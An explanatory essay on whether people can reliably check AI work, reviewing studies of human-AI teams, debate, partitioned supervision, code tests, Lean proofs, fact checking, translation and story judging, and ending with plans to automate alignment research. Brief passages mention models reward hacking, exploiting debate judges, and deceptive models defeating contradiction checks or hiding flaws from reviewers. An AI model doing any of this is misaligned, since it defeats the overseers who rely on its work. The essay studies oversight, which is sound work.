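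The results come from only four people per task, after the researchers excluded a fifth from each group who did better alone than the model did. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which overseers of a truly hard task wouldn't, although their accuracy barely rose as they went along. They were also overconfident, since when the four-person vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right on only 81% of the exam questions and 88% of the story questions.

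### What people already knew

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed these data to find out where the improvement came from. Participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages on exam questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong. The difference was larger in a second dataset from the same team, at 3.6 against 5.8. If cross-examining the model had exposed its errors, one might expect participants to have sent more messages on the questions they got right. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may often have simply answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and trusted the model if they didn't.

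A rough calculation shows that this strategy could be enough. Someone who knows the answers to 43% of four-option questions and guesses the rest will score about 57%, like the unaided participants. If they take the model's answer whenever they don't know, and the model is right on 57% of those questions, they will score

43% + 57% × 57% ≈ 75%,

which is about what the assisted participants scored. This assumes that people can tell what they know and that the model does equally well on the questions they can't answer.

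The message counts are weak evidence for this explanation, because harder questions may lead to longer conversations. The pattern also did not appear on the stories, where people and the model may have contributed different skills, such as finding a passage and interpreting it.

If the explanation is right, however, the advantage will disappear once the model correctly answers every question its judges can answer themselves. They will defer to it on the rest, so they will score the same as the model alone. To do better, they would have to notice its errors on questions they can't answer, and the exam results are little evidence that people can do this.

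### Seventy-one per cent against 75

Recchia and colleagues designed their first study so that participants would know little about the subjects. They recruited 192 people online and gave each person four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. An older OpenAI model had got three of the four right, and participants knew that it was usually but not always right. They gave a first answer, questioned the model and answered again, spending about seven minutes per question.

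They were right 55% of the time at first and 71% afterwards, which was still significantly less often than the model, at 75%, even though their instructions recommended the techniques Bowman's participants had found helpful.

Participants ended up with the right answer on 72 (38%) of the 192 occasions when the model was wrong. The overall figures imply that they also failed to give the right answer on about 100 (18%) of the 576 occasions when the model was right. To beat the model while losing that many right answers, they would have had to correct more than 54% of its errors.

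In 20 of the 72 successes, the judges contributed little, because the model argued for the right answer during the conversation after giving the wrong one when the researchers asked it beforehand. In 40 others, the judges caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer by probing it in different ways. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions probably won't work on a model that is skilled at deception or consistently wrong.

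Half the participants could read the model's arguments for both answers before questioning it. Earlier research had found that considering the alternative reduces confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Participants who could read both arguments moved less towards the model's original answer, and when that answer was wrong, they were right more often than the others. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for those who hadn't seen the arguments, but the planned test found no significant benefit.

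The researchers hadn't planned the analysis that found the advantage on the model's errors, so another study would need to confirm that advantage. It would be useful even if overall accuracy didn't rise, because accepting a wrong answer is often a worse mistake than rejecting a right one.

### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

Participants in the first study could consult only the model. In the second, 106 freelancers had about 20 minutes per question for online research, and each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they recorded how likely they thought each answer was, read GPT-4's answer, and then did their research. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. The half of the freelancers who also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up were right 73% of the time, and the others 74%. The suggestions may have been too poor to help, since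 experts thought only about 40% of them were likely to guide a non-expert's research productively.

Participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before, even when it was wrong. This was also true of those who could earn $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase to confirmation bias. Someone who expects an answer to be right may look up its claims, find that some are true, and take this as support for the conclusion. An overseer who confirms the dose in a leaflet summary may trust the whole summary more, although checking the dose can't reveal the missing warning about ibuprofen.

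A related problem is automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. Recchia and colleagues note that overseers may be biased even when they never see the model's answer, if they think they can guess it. For example, people who check whether a generally competent model is safe may expect it to pass.

The study doesn't prove that bias caused the rise in confidence. Online sources might have misled participants on the same questions that GPT-4 got wrong, even if they hadn't seen its answers first. A separate group of ten people did the same research without seeing any AI answers and also scored 73%. Two scored 90% and 88%, better than all 106 people in the main study, while another two scored 50% and 58%. The group was too small to establish much, and the researchers hadn't assigned people to it at random. But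 its results give no sign that seeing GPT-4's answer made people more accurate than doing research alone would have.

### A hundred and six experiments

Failing to beat the model is common in other fields too. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each had measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. The combinations did much better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations on average, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone:

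| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing among given options | −0.27 |
| Creating content | +0.19 |
| Person better than AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than person | −0.54 |

Two tasks from one of these experiments illustrate the last two rows. An AI was right 73% of the time on both. People who classified pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People who looked for fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept its verdicts. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. According to *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, people who matched photographs of faces with AI help didn't surpass the AI's accuracy in any of the earlier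 studies it discusses.

Choosing among options resembles verification, and creating content is generation, so the results suggest that people with AI help may contribute more as writers than as judges. One possible reason, according to Vaccaro and colleagues, is that writing can be divided up. A person can supply the idea or the specialist knowledge while the AI fills in the routine parts. In most of the decision experiments, by contrast, the AI and the person each made the whole decision, and the person had the final say.

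But only 34 of the 370 measured effects came from tasks that involved creating content, and the gain on those tasks could be due to chance, though the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. The experiments also predate today's models. If the AI systems of the time were worse at writing than at classifying, people may have had more to add to the writing. The experiments don't show whether people and AI together write better training examples than either does alone.

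People may also help by deciding what an AI should work on and when it should stop. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) had AI agents carry out entire social science studies. When the agents worked without supervision, 72% of the studies had a critical failure. That figure fell to 16% when people had to approve the research question, the method and publication, and fixed code handled the data and statistics. The main experiment combined these two changes, but a smaller experiment suggests that each helped independently.

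Another possibility is that the judges in most experiments had no chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found only ten in which some participants learned the right answer after each case. Among experiments in which the AI explained its advice, people and AI together did better than either alone when people got this feedback (+0.30, though the true effect could be zero) and worse when they didn't (−0.31). No experiment had varied the feedback, so other differences between the studies may explain the result. Feedback also requires someone who knows the answer. Overseers could practise on questions with known answers, but they might not learn to recognise the errors that models make on harder ones.

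### Two models on opposite sides

Arguments for both answers seemed to help people when the model was wrong. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, a method in which two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides which is right. If one claims that a summary of a leaflet is complete, the other can quote a warning on page four that the summary omits. The method depends on lies being easier to refute than to defend, which would make honesty the best way to win.

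Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which the judge hears from one adviser who argues for an answer chosen at random. A judge who always believed this adviser would be right only half the time. A judge can therefore do better with debate than with consultancy but still do worse than someone who accepts the model's sincere answer.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues had people judge questions about stories that only the debaters could read. The debaters, mostly from New York University's debate team, could show the judge short verified quotations. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy when humans argued, but there was no difference between the two when GPT-4 argued. However, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found a clear advantage for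 debate with AI debaters.

Two later studies used claims about the real world. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used little-known developments in science and technology, and about half their judges started with a false belief about the topic. In all four studies there were two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%:

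| Accuracy of human judges | With a single adviser | With debate |
|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 60.0% (61.4% before) | 70.1% (63.2% before) |
| Carro and colleagues | 48.8% (51.3% before) | 57.6% (41.3% before) |

A single adviser can talk judges out of the right answer. In the COVID-19 study, only 49% of judges who started with the right answer still had it after the adviser argued for the wrong one. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges became less accurate as single advisers became more persuasive, but more accurate as debaters became more persuasive. Their human judges also had a good sense of when they might be wrong. On the 65% of questions where they were at least 75% confident after reading a debate, they were right 94% of the time.

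These studies show that people judge better with debate than without it, but they probably don't show that people with debate do better than they would by trusting the model. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, people scored 60% when they had seen neither the story nor a debate and 88% when they judged debates, while an AI that could read the story scored 92.5% by answering directly. The AI and the people answered different sets of questions, so the comparison is rough. In the study by Carro and colleagues, GPT-5.2 was right 84.8% of the time before it read any debate, far more often than people were after reading one. Even a weighted vote among several human judges was right only 65.3% of the time.

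Debate, however, is meant for models that might not answer sincerely, and such models' record on ordinary questions is a poor guide to how far people can trust them. No one knows whether debate works on such models. Khan and colleagues note that their debaters had been trained with RLHF, which tends to make models honest, and that the judges relied on verified quotations. Without the quotations, a debater arguing for the wrong answer could have invented a different story.

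Results with AI judges are more mixed. Carro and colleagues report that when Kenton and colleagues (2024) had weaker models judge stronger ones, debate didn't consistently beat answering directly unless the debaters had information the judge lacked. In another of Kenton's experiments, which Recchia and colleagues describe, the stronger model defended the answer it preferred, either alone or against an opponent. Adding the opponent made judges more accurate when the model was wrong and less accurate when it was right, with no consistent advantage overall.

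Debate may also become less reliable as the gap in ability between judge and debaters widens. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate had the highest success rate at a given gap, but all four did worse as the overseen system became stronger. Carro and colleagues cite one recent study in which training with debate reduced reward hacking, where a model earns reward by exploiting flaws in how people or programs score it. In another, models trained with debate got better at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge.

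### Ruling out one answer each

In debate, a single judge still has to decide which answer is right. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, ask much less of each person. A cardiologist, for example, may not know what is wrong with a patient but may be sure that it isn't heart disease. For a question with K possible answers, each from a different field, the researchers pick one of the K specialists at random and ask only whether the answer from their field is correct. A yes identifies the correct answer, while a no rules out one option.

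A model that is right never chooses the option that the specialist ruled out. A model that is wrong chooses it one time in K − 1, because the specialist was equally likely to rule out any of the wrong options. If q is the share of these questions on which the model avoids the ruled-out option, its accuracy is therefore

A = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2).

With four options, a model that avoids the ruled-out one 90% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%, even though nobody knows the right answer to any of the questions. But matching the precision of an estimate based on full answers takes 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many labels, where K is the number of options and A is the model's accuracy. That is about four times as many in this example, and more than twelve times as many with ten options and the same accuracy.

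The specialists don't need to see the model's answer, so it can't bias them. Human-authored targets share this advantage, but the specialists' labels only rule out answers. Yin and colleagues also used the estimated accuracy to guide an automatic search for better AI agents, and the agents improved.

The method measures how often a model is right, but it can't confirm an individual answer. It also requires a fixed list of options that belong to separate fields, which a leaflet summary or a research plan doesn't have. Specialists' mistakes distort the result. If they wrongly reject the correct option 10% of the time, the model with 70% accuracy will appear to have about 64%. The specialists therefore have to be highly reliable in their own fields, even when the model knows more than any of them about the whole question.

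## Where checking is dependable: code, proofs, facts, translation and prose

In some domains, overseers can rely on more than opinion, because they can run a program or have a computer check a proof step by step. A cardiologist who rules out heart disease gives an opinion, as does anyone who judges a debate or compares two summaries.

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei argues that the easier a task's solutions are to check, the easier it is to train AI to do the task. In the ideal case, everyone agrees on what a good solution is, each check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the results closely reflect the solution's quality, and the check can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. One such task is finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons with sides of length one.

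A check that works well for training may still miss things that overseers care about. Wei writes that a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to build, but any layperson can quickly verify whether it works. A layperson can see that the photos load, but not whether the site stores passwords safely. Other tasks take longer to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in seconds, but testing whether it is healthy for most people would take years.

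Preparation can make checking easier. Marking a contest problem is trivial with an answer key, and a good set of tests saves a reviewer from reading code line by line. Somebody still has to write the key or the tests, so preparation helps most when many answers need checking.

How far overseers can rely on checking in a given domain depends on four questions:

- Is there a test outside human opinion? Such a test can expose a mistake that all the judges share.
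- Does the test cover everything people want? If not, a bad answer can pass.
- How soon do errors show? Judges who quickly find out that they were wrong can improve, and they can correct the error before anyone relies on it.
- Can overseers state the standard before they see an answer? If so, a persuasive answer can't change it.

### Code that passes its tests

A test runs a program on an example and checks the result. Once someone has written the test, running it on a thousand more programs takes almost no effort.

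*Research Update* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compares whether code passes tests with whether it is fit for use. An agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code passed the developers' tests, which the agent couldn't see, 38% of the time, give or take 19 points.

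The researchers then examined 15 of the attempts by hand. The project could not have merged any of them without substantial further work. Four had passed every test, but one of these got the core function wrong, three had inadequate documentation, and all four lacked proper tests of their own.

The researchers estimated very roughly that repairing the code that had passed would take 26 minutes on average, a third of the time people needed for the whole task. A developer would therefore still save time unless reading the agent's code and finding its faults took more than the remaining 52 minutes.

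In a larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes to those projects. METR didn't tell them which changes came from AI. Most of the changes had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark. The maintainers would have rejected about half of those that passed, even after METR adjusted for noise in their decisions. Some of the rejected changes were only badly written, but others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the problem.

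Failing the tests was much better evidence that a change was bad than passing them was that it was good. METR also showed the maintainers 31 changes that had failed, covering 27 problems, and found only one problem on which the tests had rejected a valid solution. Overseers can therefore trust such tests to reject code, but not to approve it. The choice of standard also greatly affects how capable a model seems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about 50 minutes when judged by the tests, but only on tasks of about eight minutes when judged by the maintainers.

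The maintainers weren't a perfect standard either. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers approved only 68% of them. On average, they rated these changes as 90% of the way to acceptable, so they seem to have disagreed with the original decisions mostly over minor issues.

METR corrects for this strictness by dividing by 68%. If the maintainers approve 34% of a model's changes, METR counts 50% as fit to merge. This assumes that maintainers never approve an unfit change. If they approved one unfit change in ten, the true share would be

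(34% − 10%) / (68% − 10%) ≈ 41%.

The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas people usually revise their code after a review. METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of better work, and the newest one it tested dates from 2025. The benchmark has also aged. According to *Passing tests are not enough* (Baker, 2026), OpenAI argued in February 2026 that test design and contamination limit what SWE-bench Verified can show about leading models. Contamination occurs when a model has already seen a benchmark's problems in training.

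### Specifications that allow too much

Testing checks a program on some inputs, while a formal verification tool such as Dafny can prove that the program meets a written specification on every possible input. Specifications can contain mistakes, and they are laborious to write, as Wentworth objected.

A specification can be too loose, like the one for sorting that an empty list satisfied. To detect this, *VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2026) has the tool check both whether the program meets the specification and whether the specification rules out every other result. Suppose a program returns the larger of two numbers, but its specification requires only a result at least as large as the first. Given 3 and 5, the specification also allows 4, so it fails the second check.

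This catches specifications that are too loose, but not a mistake that the program and the specification share. If the program returns the smaller of two numbers instead of the larger, and the specification also requires the smaller, the two match. To catch such mistakes, the researchers propose translating the specification back into ordinary language and having users confirm that it describes what they wanted, which again relies on human judgement.

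Expert-written specifications often contain errors. An earlier analysis found that 10% of the specifications in one collection of simple programs were wrong, and Zeng, Che and colleagues found errors or ambiguities in another 18%. More than a quarter were therefore flawed, even though no persuasive answer had misled the experts who wrote them.

### What Lean checks and what people still have to read

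Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems write mathematical definitions, theorems and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. It rejects a proof that skips the hardest step with a phrase like "standard arguments", as AI solutions in *First Proof* often did.

But Lean can't check whether a theorem is the one people wanted. Mathematicians have long tried to prove that there are infinitely many primes p for which p + 2 is also prime, as with 11 and 13. Suppose someone instead writes that there are infinitely many numbers p such that, if p is prime, then p + 2 is prime. Lean would accept a short proof of this, because every p that isn't prime, such as 4, 6 or 8, meets the condition automatically.

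On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A Lean version of the proof followed the next day. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture concerns how little room is needed to turn a needle. OpenAI announced the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

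A person can know that the formal theorem is true without following the argument. Scientific American wrote of another OpenAI proof, about the equations of fluid flow, that certification in Lean "all but guarantees its correctness". But a person still has to read the formal theorem and the definitions it uses, and compare it with the conjecture. For local smoothing, this includes checking that the theorem covers every dimension, since a correct proof for three dimensions alone could leave the Kakeya conjecture open in higher ones. The reader should also check the list of axioms, because an added axiom could include part of the conclusion.

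Checking a translation into Lean is far less work than checking a proof. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a company blog post about one release, this meant reading twelve statements instead of 249 pages.

However, someone still has to read the results. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, examined 372 results that OpenAI released on 6 October. Of these, 42% came with complete Lean proofs, but four days later nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs in the release, and 14 others had needed repairs, which Leech and his co-authors consider normal at the frontier of mathematics.

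A Lean proof may also cover less than the paper it accompanies. In December 2026, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by finding a space that has the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. As GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains, Lean accepted one such counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. OpenAI also claims in its six papers that there are infinitely many. Someone who hears only that the result "passed Lean" could easily assume that Lean checked this larger claim too.

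Also in October, OpenAI's models disproved the exponential time hypothesis, according to which the time needed to solve 3-SAT puzzles grows exponentially with the number of variables. Solving very large puzzles therefore takes less time than most computer scientists had believed, though this doesn't show that solving them is as easy as checking a solution.

People can also know that a theorem is true without understanding it. OpenAI calls its manuscripts "raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them. Saad-Falcon and colleagues point out that Lean can't process every mathematical proof. Most questions that overseers face have no formal statement.

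### Facts and the time it takes to look them up

Overseers can check factual claims against sources rather than rely on their own opinion. How long this takes depends on how the answer uses its sources. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, had people evaluate seven systems, from ones that mostly quote their sources to ones that freely reword and combine them. As answers moved away from quotation, people rated them up to 200% more useful but took up to three times as long to check the cited information, and the share of properly cited sentences fell by as much as half.

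To check a quotation, a reader only has to find it in the source and make sure it isn't taken out of context. A reworded sentence may combine several sources. In one example, the statement that Jupiter's largest moon is 5,268 km in diameter relies on one source that names Ganymede as the largest moon and another that gives its diameter. The reader has to check both sources and the step that connects them. Overseers can make checking easier by insisting on quotations, but they will get less useful answers. Worledge and colleagues assumed that the sources were reliable, so a correct citation to a bad source would pass these checks.

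When the facts come from a table of data, software can take the reader to the right entry. Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*, had models write summaries of basketball games with references to the table instead of numbers. A program then filled in each number and linked it to its source. The links reduced people's average checking time by 20%. More than 99% of the links pointed to the right entry, compared with less than half when a program searched the table for matching values, since the same number can appear in several places.

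But links help readers check only what an answer contains. To catch a missing warning, an overseer has to read the whole leaflet or have a list of what the summary should include.

Checking every claim in a long answer can also take more work than writing the answer. Wei notes this may be true of an essay. Suppose an essay makes 40 factual claims, two of them false, and each claim takes two minutes to check. Checking them all would take 80 minutes. An overseer who checks ten at random would save an hour but have a 56% chance of missing both errors.

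### When a model can check facts it can't supply

Overseers might ask a model to check the facts instead. Davidson and colleagues found that models are better at recognising facts than at supplying them, but only after enough exposure to those facts in training.

Researchers invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and trained eight open models on reworded versions of them. During training, they tested whether the models could name the cure and whether they could tell true statements about it from false ones. The models learned to recognise the facts before they could supply them. With more training, most learned to do both, and the gap between the two abilities shrank. When the models were then trained on unrelated facts, their ability to supply the invented ones collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly.

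They found the same pattern in leading models such as GPT 5.4, using real facts from 2002 to 2024. S&P 500 share prices get a lot of coverage, basketball scores less and winning lottery numbers very little. For the most obscure facts, models could neither give nor recognise the right answer. With more coverage they could recognise it but not give it, and with more still they could do both. Models never fully reached that last stage with lottery numbers from any year.

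A model may also be unable to check the obscure facts an overseer wants help with. It has little advantage as a checker of well-known facts because it can already supply them.

Changes to a fact cause a different problem. When Davidson and colleagues retrained models on a new answer, the models gave that answer but accepted both the old and new answers as correct. If the maximum dose of a drug fell from two tablets to one, a model might write the new dose in its own summaries and still approve someone else's summary that gives the old one.

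These results are about models, and the study didn't test at what point, if any, people's advantage in checking disappears. An overseer who can open the leaflet also doesn't have to rely on memory, whether generating an answer or checking one.

### Translators who no longer set the standard

For decades, researchers judged machine translations by comparing them with a reference translation written by a person, which assumes that the person's version is better. Researchers can test this assumption with the annual evaluations at WMT, a machine translation conference, where annotators mark errors in the human reference as they do in the machine translations, rather than assuming the reference is correct.

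*REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) compiles results in which the human reference translation ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. In 2024 it came second of 15 from Japanese to Chinese and eighth of 15 from English to Spanish, while two references from English to German came sixth and ninth of 19. By 2025, according to research the paper cites, systems based on language models could match or exceed human translation on standard benchmarks.

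Annotators marked at least one error in 19% to 87% of the references' segments, depending on the languages and the year. These percentages are hard to compare because different annotators working under different guidelines mark different numbers of errors, so the ranks within each evaluation are better evidence. For example, the English–Chinese reference of 2022 ranked first with errors marked in 86% of its segments, while the English–Spanish reference of 2024 ranked eighth with errors marked in only 19%.

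Despite these ranks, some people may still translate better than the machines. In 2023, one reference came 12th of 16 while the others came first, so much depends on which translators the organisers hire and probably on how much time they get. But training a model to imitate references worse than its own translations may make the model worse, as could happen with DITTO.

Errors in reference translations also affect automatic scoring. Kim and colleagues replaced names in good references, for example changing Vicente Siso to Pablo Picasso in a sentence about a painting exhibition, then scored the same translations against both versions. The two most robust scoring programs gave a higher score when the reference had the wrong name in 23% and 27% of cases. When the programs ranked nine translation systems, such errors changed the order of up to eight of the 36 pairs.

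People did much better. Native speakers who saw the source text with a clean reference and a corrupted one preferred the clean one in 99.8% of cases, and the rest were ties. But some of the corruptions were crude, such as a sentence in the wrong language, and errors are easier to spot beside the correct version. An overseer who sees only the sentence about Picasso has to notice the name and look at the source.

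People still judged translations at WMT in 2026. *In the Blind* (2026) reports that annotators marked 561,481 errors in the output of 48 systems and graded each as minor or major. Because they marked the exact words that were wrong, another person can check their judgments.

People may produce better translations by editing a machine's draft than by starting from scratch. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) reports a ranking by an AI judge in which human edits of machine translations came first on average, while translations that people wrote from scratch came in the middle. But the judge may have ranked the edited translations higher because of their additional polish, or because they tend to stay close to the structure of the original.

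In the 2024 evaluations, annotators rated machine translations above those by professional translators, so they could apparently recognise better translations than the professionals had written. This is some evidence that judging is now the more useful human job in translation. But the annotators didn't translate the texts themselves, so nobody compared how well the same people translate and judge.

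### Stories and the taste of their judges

A checker can use the source text to confirm that at least the names and numbers in a translation are right. There is no comparable reference for a short story, and its writer may never find out that it was dull.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether small models can recognise better stories than they usually write. A model wrote several stories for the same prompt, compared every pair and selected the story that won most often. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, the selected stories beat unselected ones more than half the time, even when the model chose between only two. The advantage grew with the number of stories to choose from and was larger for the bigger of two models.

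The researchers then used such comparisons for training, with a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge. Earlier methods had given the judge a fixed rubric and used its scores as the reward. Those scores rose nearly to the maximum, but the stories didn't consistently improve. Motwani and colleagues instead started with one criterion and added another every 100 steps, giving the newest half the weight and dividing the rest equally among the older ones. This kept the model from exploiting any one criterion for too long, and the model was still improving after 1,000 steps.

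Human judges preferred the trained model's stories to the starting model's 70.5% of the time, so the small model's taste was close enough to theirs to be useful. But the researchers measured the gap between a model's writing and its own selections, as scored by another AI. They didn't ask people to write stories, so the experiment can't show whether people are better at judging stories than at writing them.

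The choice of judges also matters. Chakrabarty and colleagues asked both trained and lay readers to compare human writing with an AI's imitations of well-known authors. When the AI had received only instructions and examples in its prompt, the trained readers strongly preferred the human writers, while the lay readers' verdicts were mixed. After fine-tuning, the trained readers preferred the AI's imitations, and the lay readers also shifted towards the AI. Developers who had asked only lay readers about the prompted model could have missed weaknesses that were obvious to the trained readers.

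An expert who disagrees with a layperson about code or mathematics is usually right, but this is less clear for fiction. If a story is meant for a general audience, lay readers' enjoyment is part of what makes it good, and a model trained on experts' preferences might please those readers less. Developers therefore have to decide who the writing is for before they hire judges.

### Choosing what to rely on

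If a test exists, it makes sense to run it first, because a failure is often strong evidence against the answer and people can then concentrate on what the test doesn't cover. If the likely error is an omission, overseers probably gain more from checking the answer against a list written in advance than from rereading it. None of these studies compared all the options across domains, so the last column of the table is a judgement based on the evidence for each.

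| Domain | Test outside human opinion | What the test misses | When errors show | Can overseers state the standard first? | What to rely on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Running it on test cases | Readability, many security holes, damage to other code | Crashes at once, security holes perhaps years later | Partly, as tests or a specification | Testing to reject code, then human judgement of what passes |
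| Proofs in Lean | The kernel's check of every step | Whether the formal theorem is the intended one | At once for a faulty step, on reading for a wrong theorem | Yes, as the theorem | Testing, after people have read the theorem, definitions and axioms |
| Facts | Reliable sources | Omissions, errors in the sources | When someone looks them up | Often, as a list of what to include | Human judgement with sources at hand, plus a human-authored list |
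| Translation | The source text, for names and numbers | Style and tone | When someone compares it with the source | Only loosely, since many translations are good | Human judgement, with edited drafts as targets |
| Prose for general readers | None | – | Slowly or never | Only in part | Human judgement, by the intended readers or experts |
| Prose in one person's voice | None | – | When that person reads it | Yes, through examples | Human-authored targets, written by that person |

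## Alignment research as a test of human checking

Alignment research combines most of these kinds of work. Researchers write code, run experiments, sometimes prove theorems, and argue about what their results mean for systems that nobody has built yet. Plans to hand this research to AI, such as Leike's, depend on people being able to judge the AI's work, so the dispute about checking centres on this field.

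In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains that people would want to automate this research because making very powerful AI safe could take a huge amount of work in a short time, and human researchers are slow and scarce. But he thinks misjudging alignment research could do more harm than misjudging research in other fields. If reviewers approve a faulty argument that a model is safe, developers may not get another try, as they would if a faulty idea for making AI more capable led to a failed training run.

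### What people can measure

Carlsmith sorts alignment research by how people judge it. Some of it aims to change a single number, such as how often a model flatters its users. Much of the rest resembles ordinary science. One team, for example, fine-tuned models on insecure code and found that they became notably misaligned. Other researchers can judge that experiment by repeating it, proposing explanations and testing what each one predicts, though no single number measures how good it was.

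The rest is conceptual research, which people can judge only by thinking and arguing about it. It includes describing ways in which AI could become dangerous, defining what an agent is, and making the overall case that a system is safe. Whether research counts as conceptual depends on the available tests, not the kind of thinking involved. Relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because physicists could test its predictions. He thinks people have a good record of judging science and mathematics but a weak one in philosophy and forecasting, where disagreements tend to persist.

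Even measurable work depends on someone first judging what to measure. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) therefore groups benchmark design with conceptual research, although designing the benchmark is often the hardest part of running experiments. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (2026), a post by the forum writer frmsaul, lists resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) among the tasks with an easily verified number. It is much harder to measure whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

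### Judging the work or its source

People can judge a piece of work by examining it, which Carlsmith calls output-focused evaluation, or by examining whoever or whatever produced it, which he calls process-focused evaluation. To find out whether a string theory textbook is accurate, for example, a reader can try to follow the physics, or ask who reviewed the book and what reputation the professors who wrote it have. Most real judgements mix the two methods.

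He gives the example of an employer who reviews an employee's code. The review may catch honest mistakes but miss bugs that the employee has deliberately hidden. If the employer has good reason to believe that the employee isn't hiding anything, the same review may be enough. Researchers usually have such reasons to trust their colleagues. They have fewer reasons to trust an AI, so they may need to examine its work more closely.

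For an AI, judging the process largely means predicting how it will behave on tasks that people can't check. Suppose people can grade physics problems of difficulty 1 and 2 but not 3. They can train a model on difficulty 1 and see whether it does well at difficulty 2, which gives some evidence about difficulty 3. They can also study the model's written reasoning and internal activity for signs of its goals.

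Carlsmith's plan is to automate experimental alignment research first, because people can judge it comparatively well, and then have the automated researchers improve the methods for judging conceptual work. They could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether AI help lets people find mistakes they miss on their own. They could withhold recent string theory results from a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other specialties can use the model to reproduce those results. They could test forecasts against events that happened after the model's training data ends.

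The plan requires people to judge research at the level of top human experts, which is substantially easier than judging work far beyond it. Even so, Carlsmith doubts that a large team of untrained workers could evaluate new string theory, however much AI help they had, and human experts might one day be in a similar position. He also accepts that arguing for the safety of the first automated researchers is partly conceptual work. The plan depends on people being able to do this part without major conceptual advances, and he is "cautiously optimistic" that they can.

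### Nine copies of Claude

In 2026 Anthropic tested how far AI can get on alignment problems with a measurable outcome. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a problem that resembles human oversight of smarter AI: how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. Leike was one of the researchers. The measure of success was the performance gap recovered,

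PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where the ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the weak teacher is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 65%, the PGR is 0.25.

In the main task, the models predicted which of two chat answers people had preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The copies of Claude proposed their own methods, ran the experiments and shared their findings. They reached 0.97 after five days and 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. The labels that counted as correct came from human preferences, so the student almost matched a model trained directly on people's judgements, including their errors.

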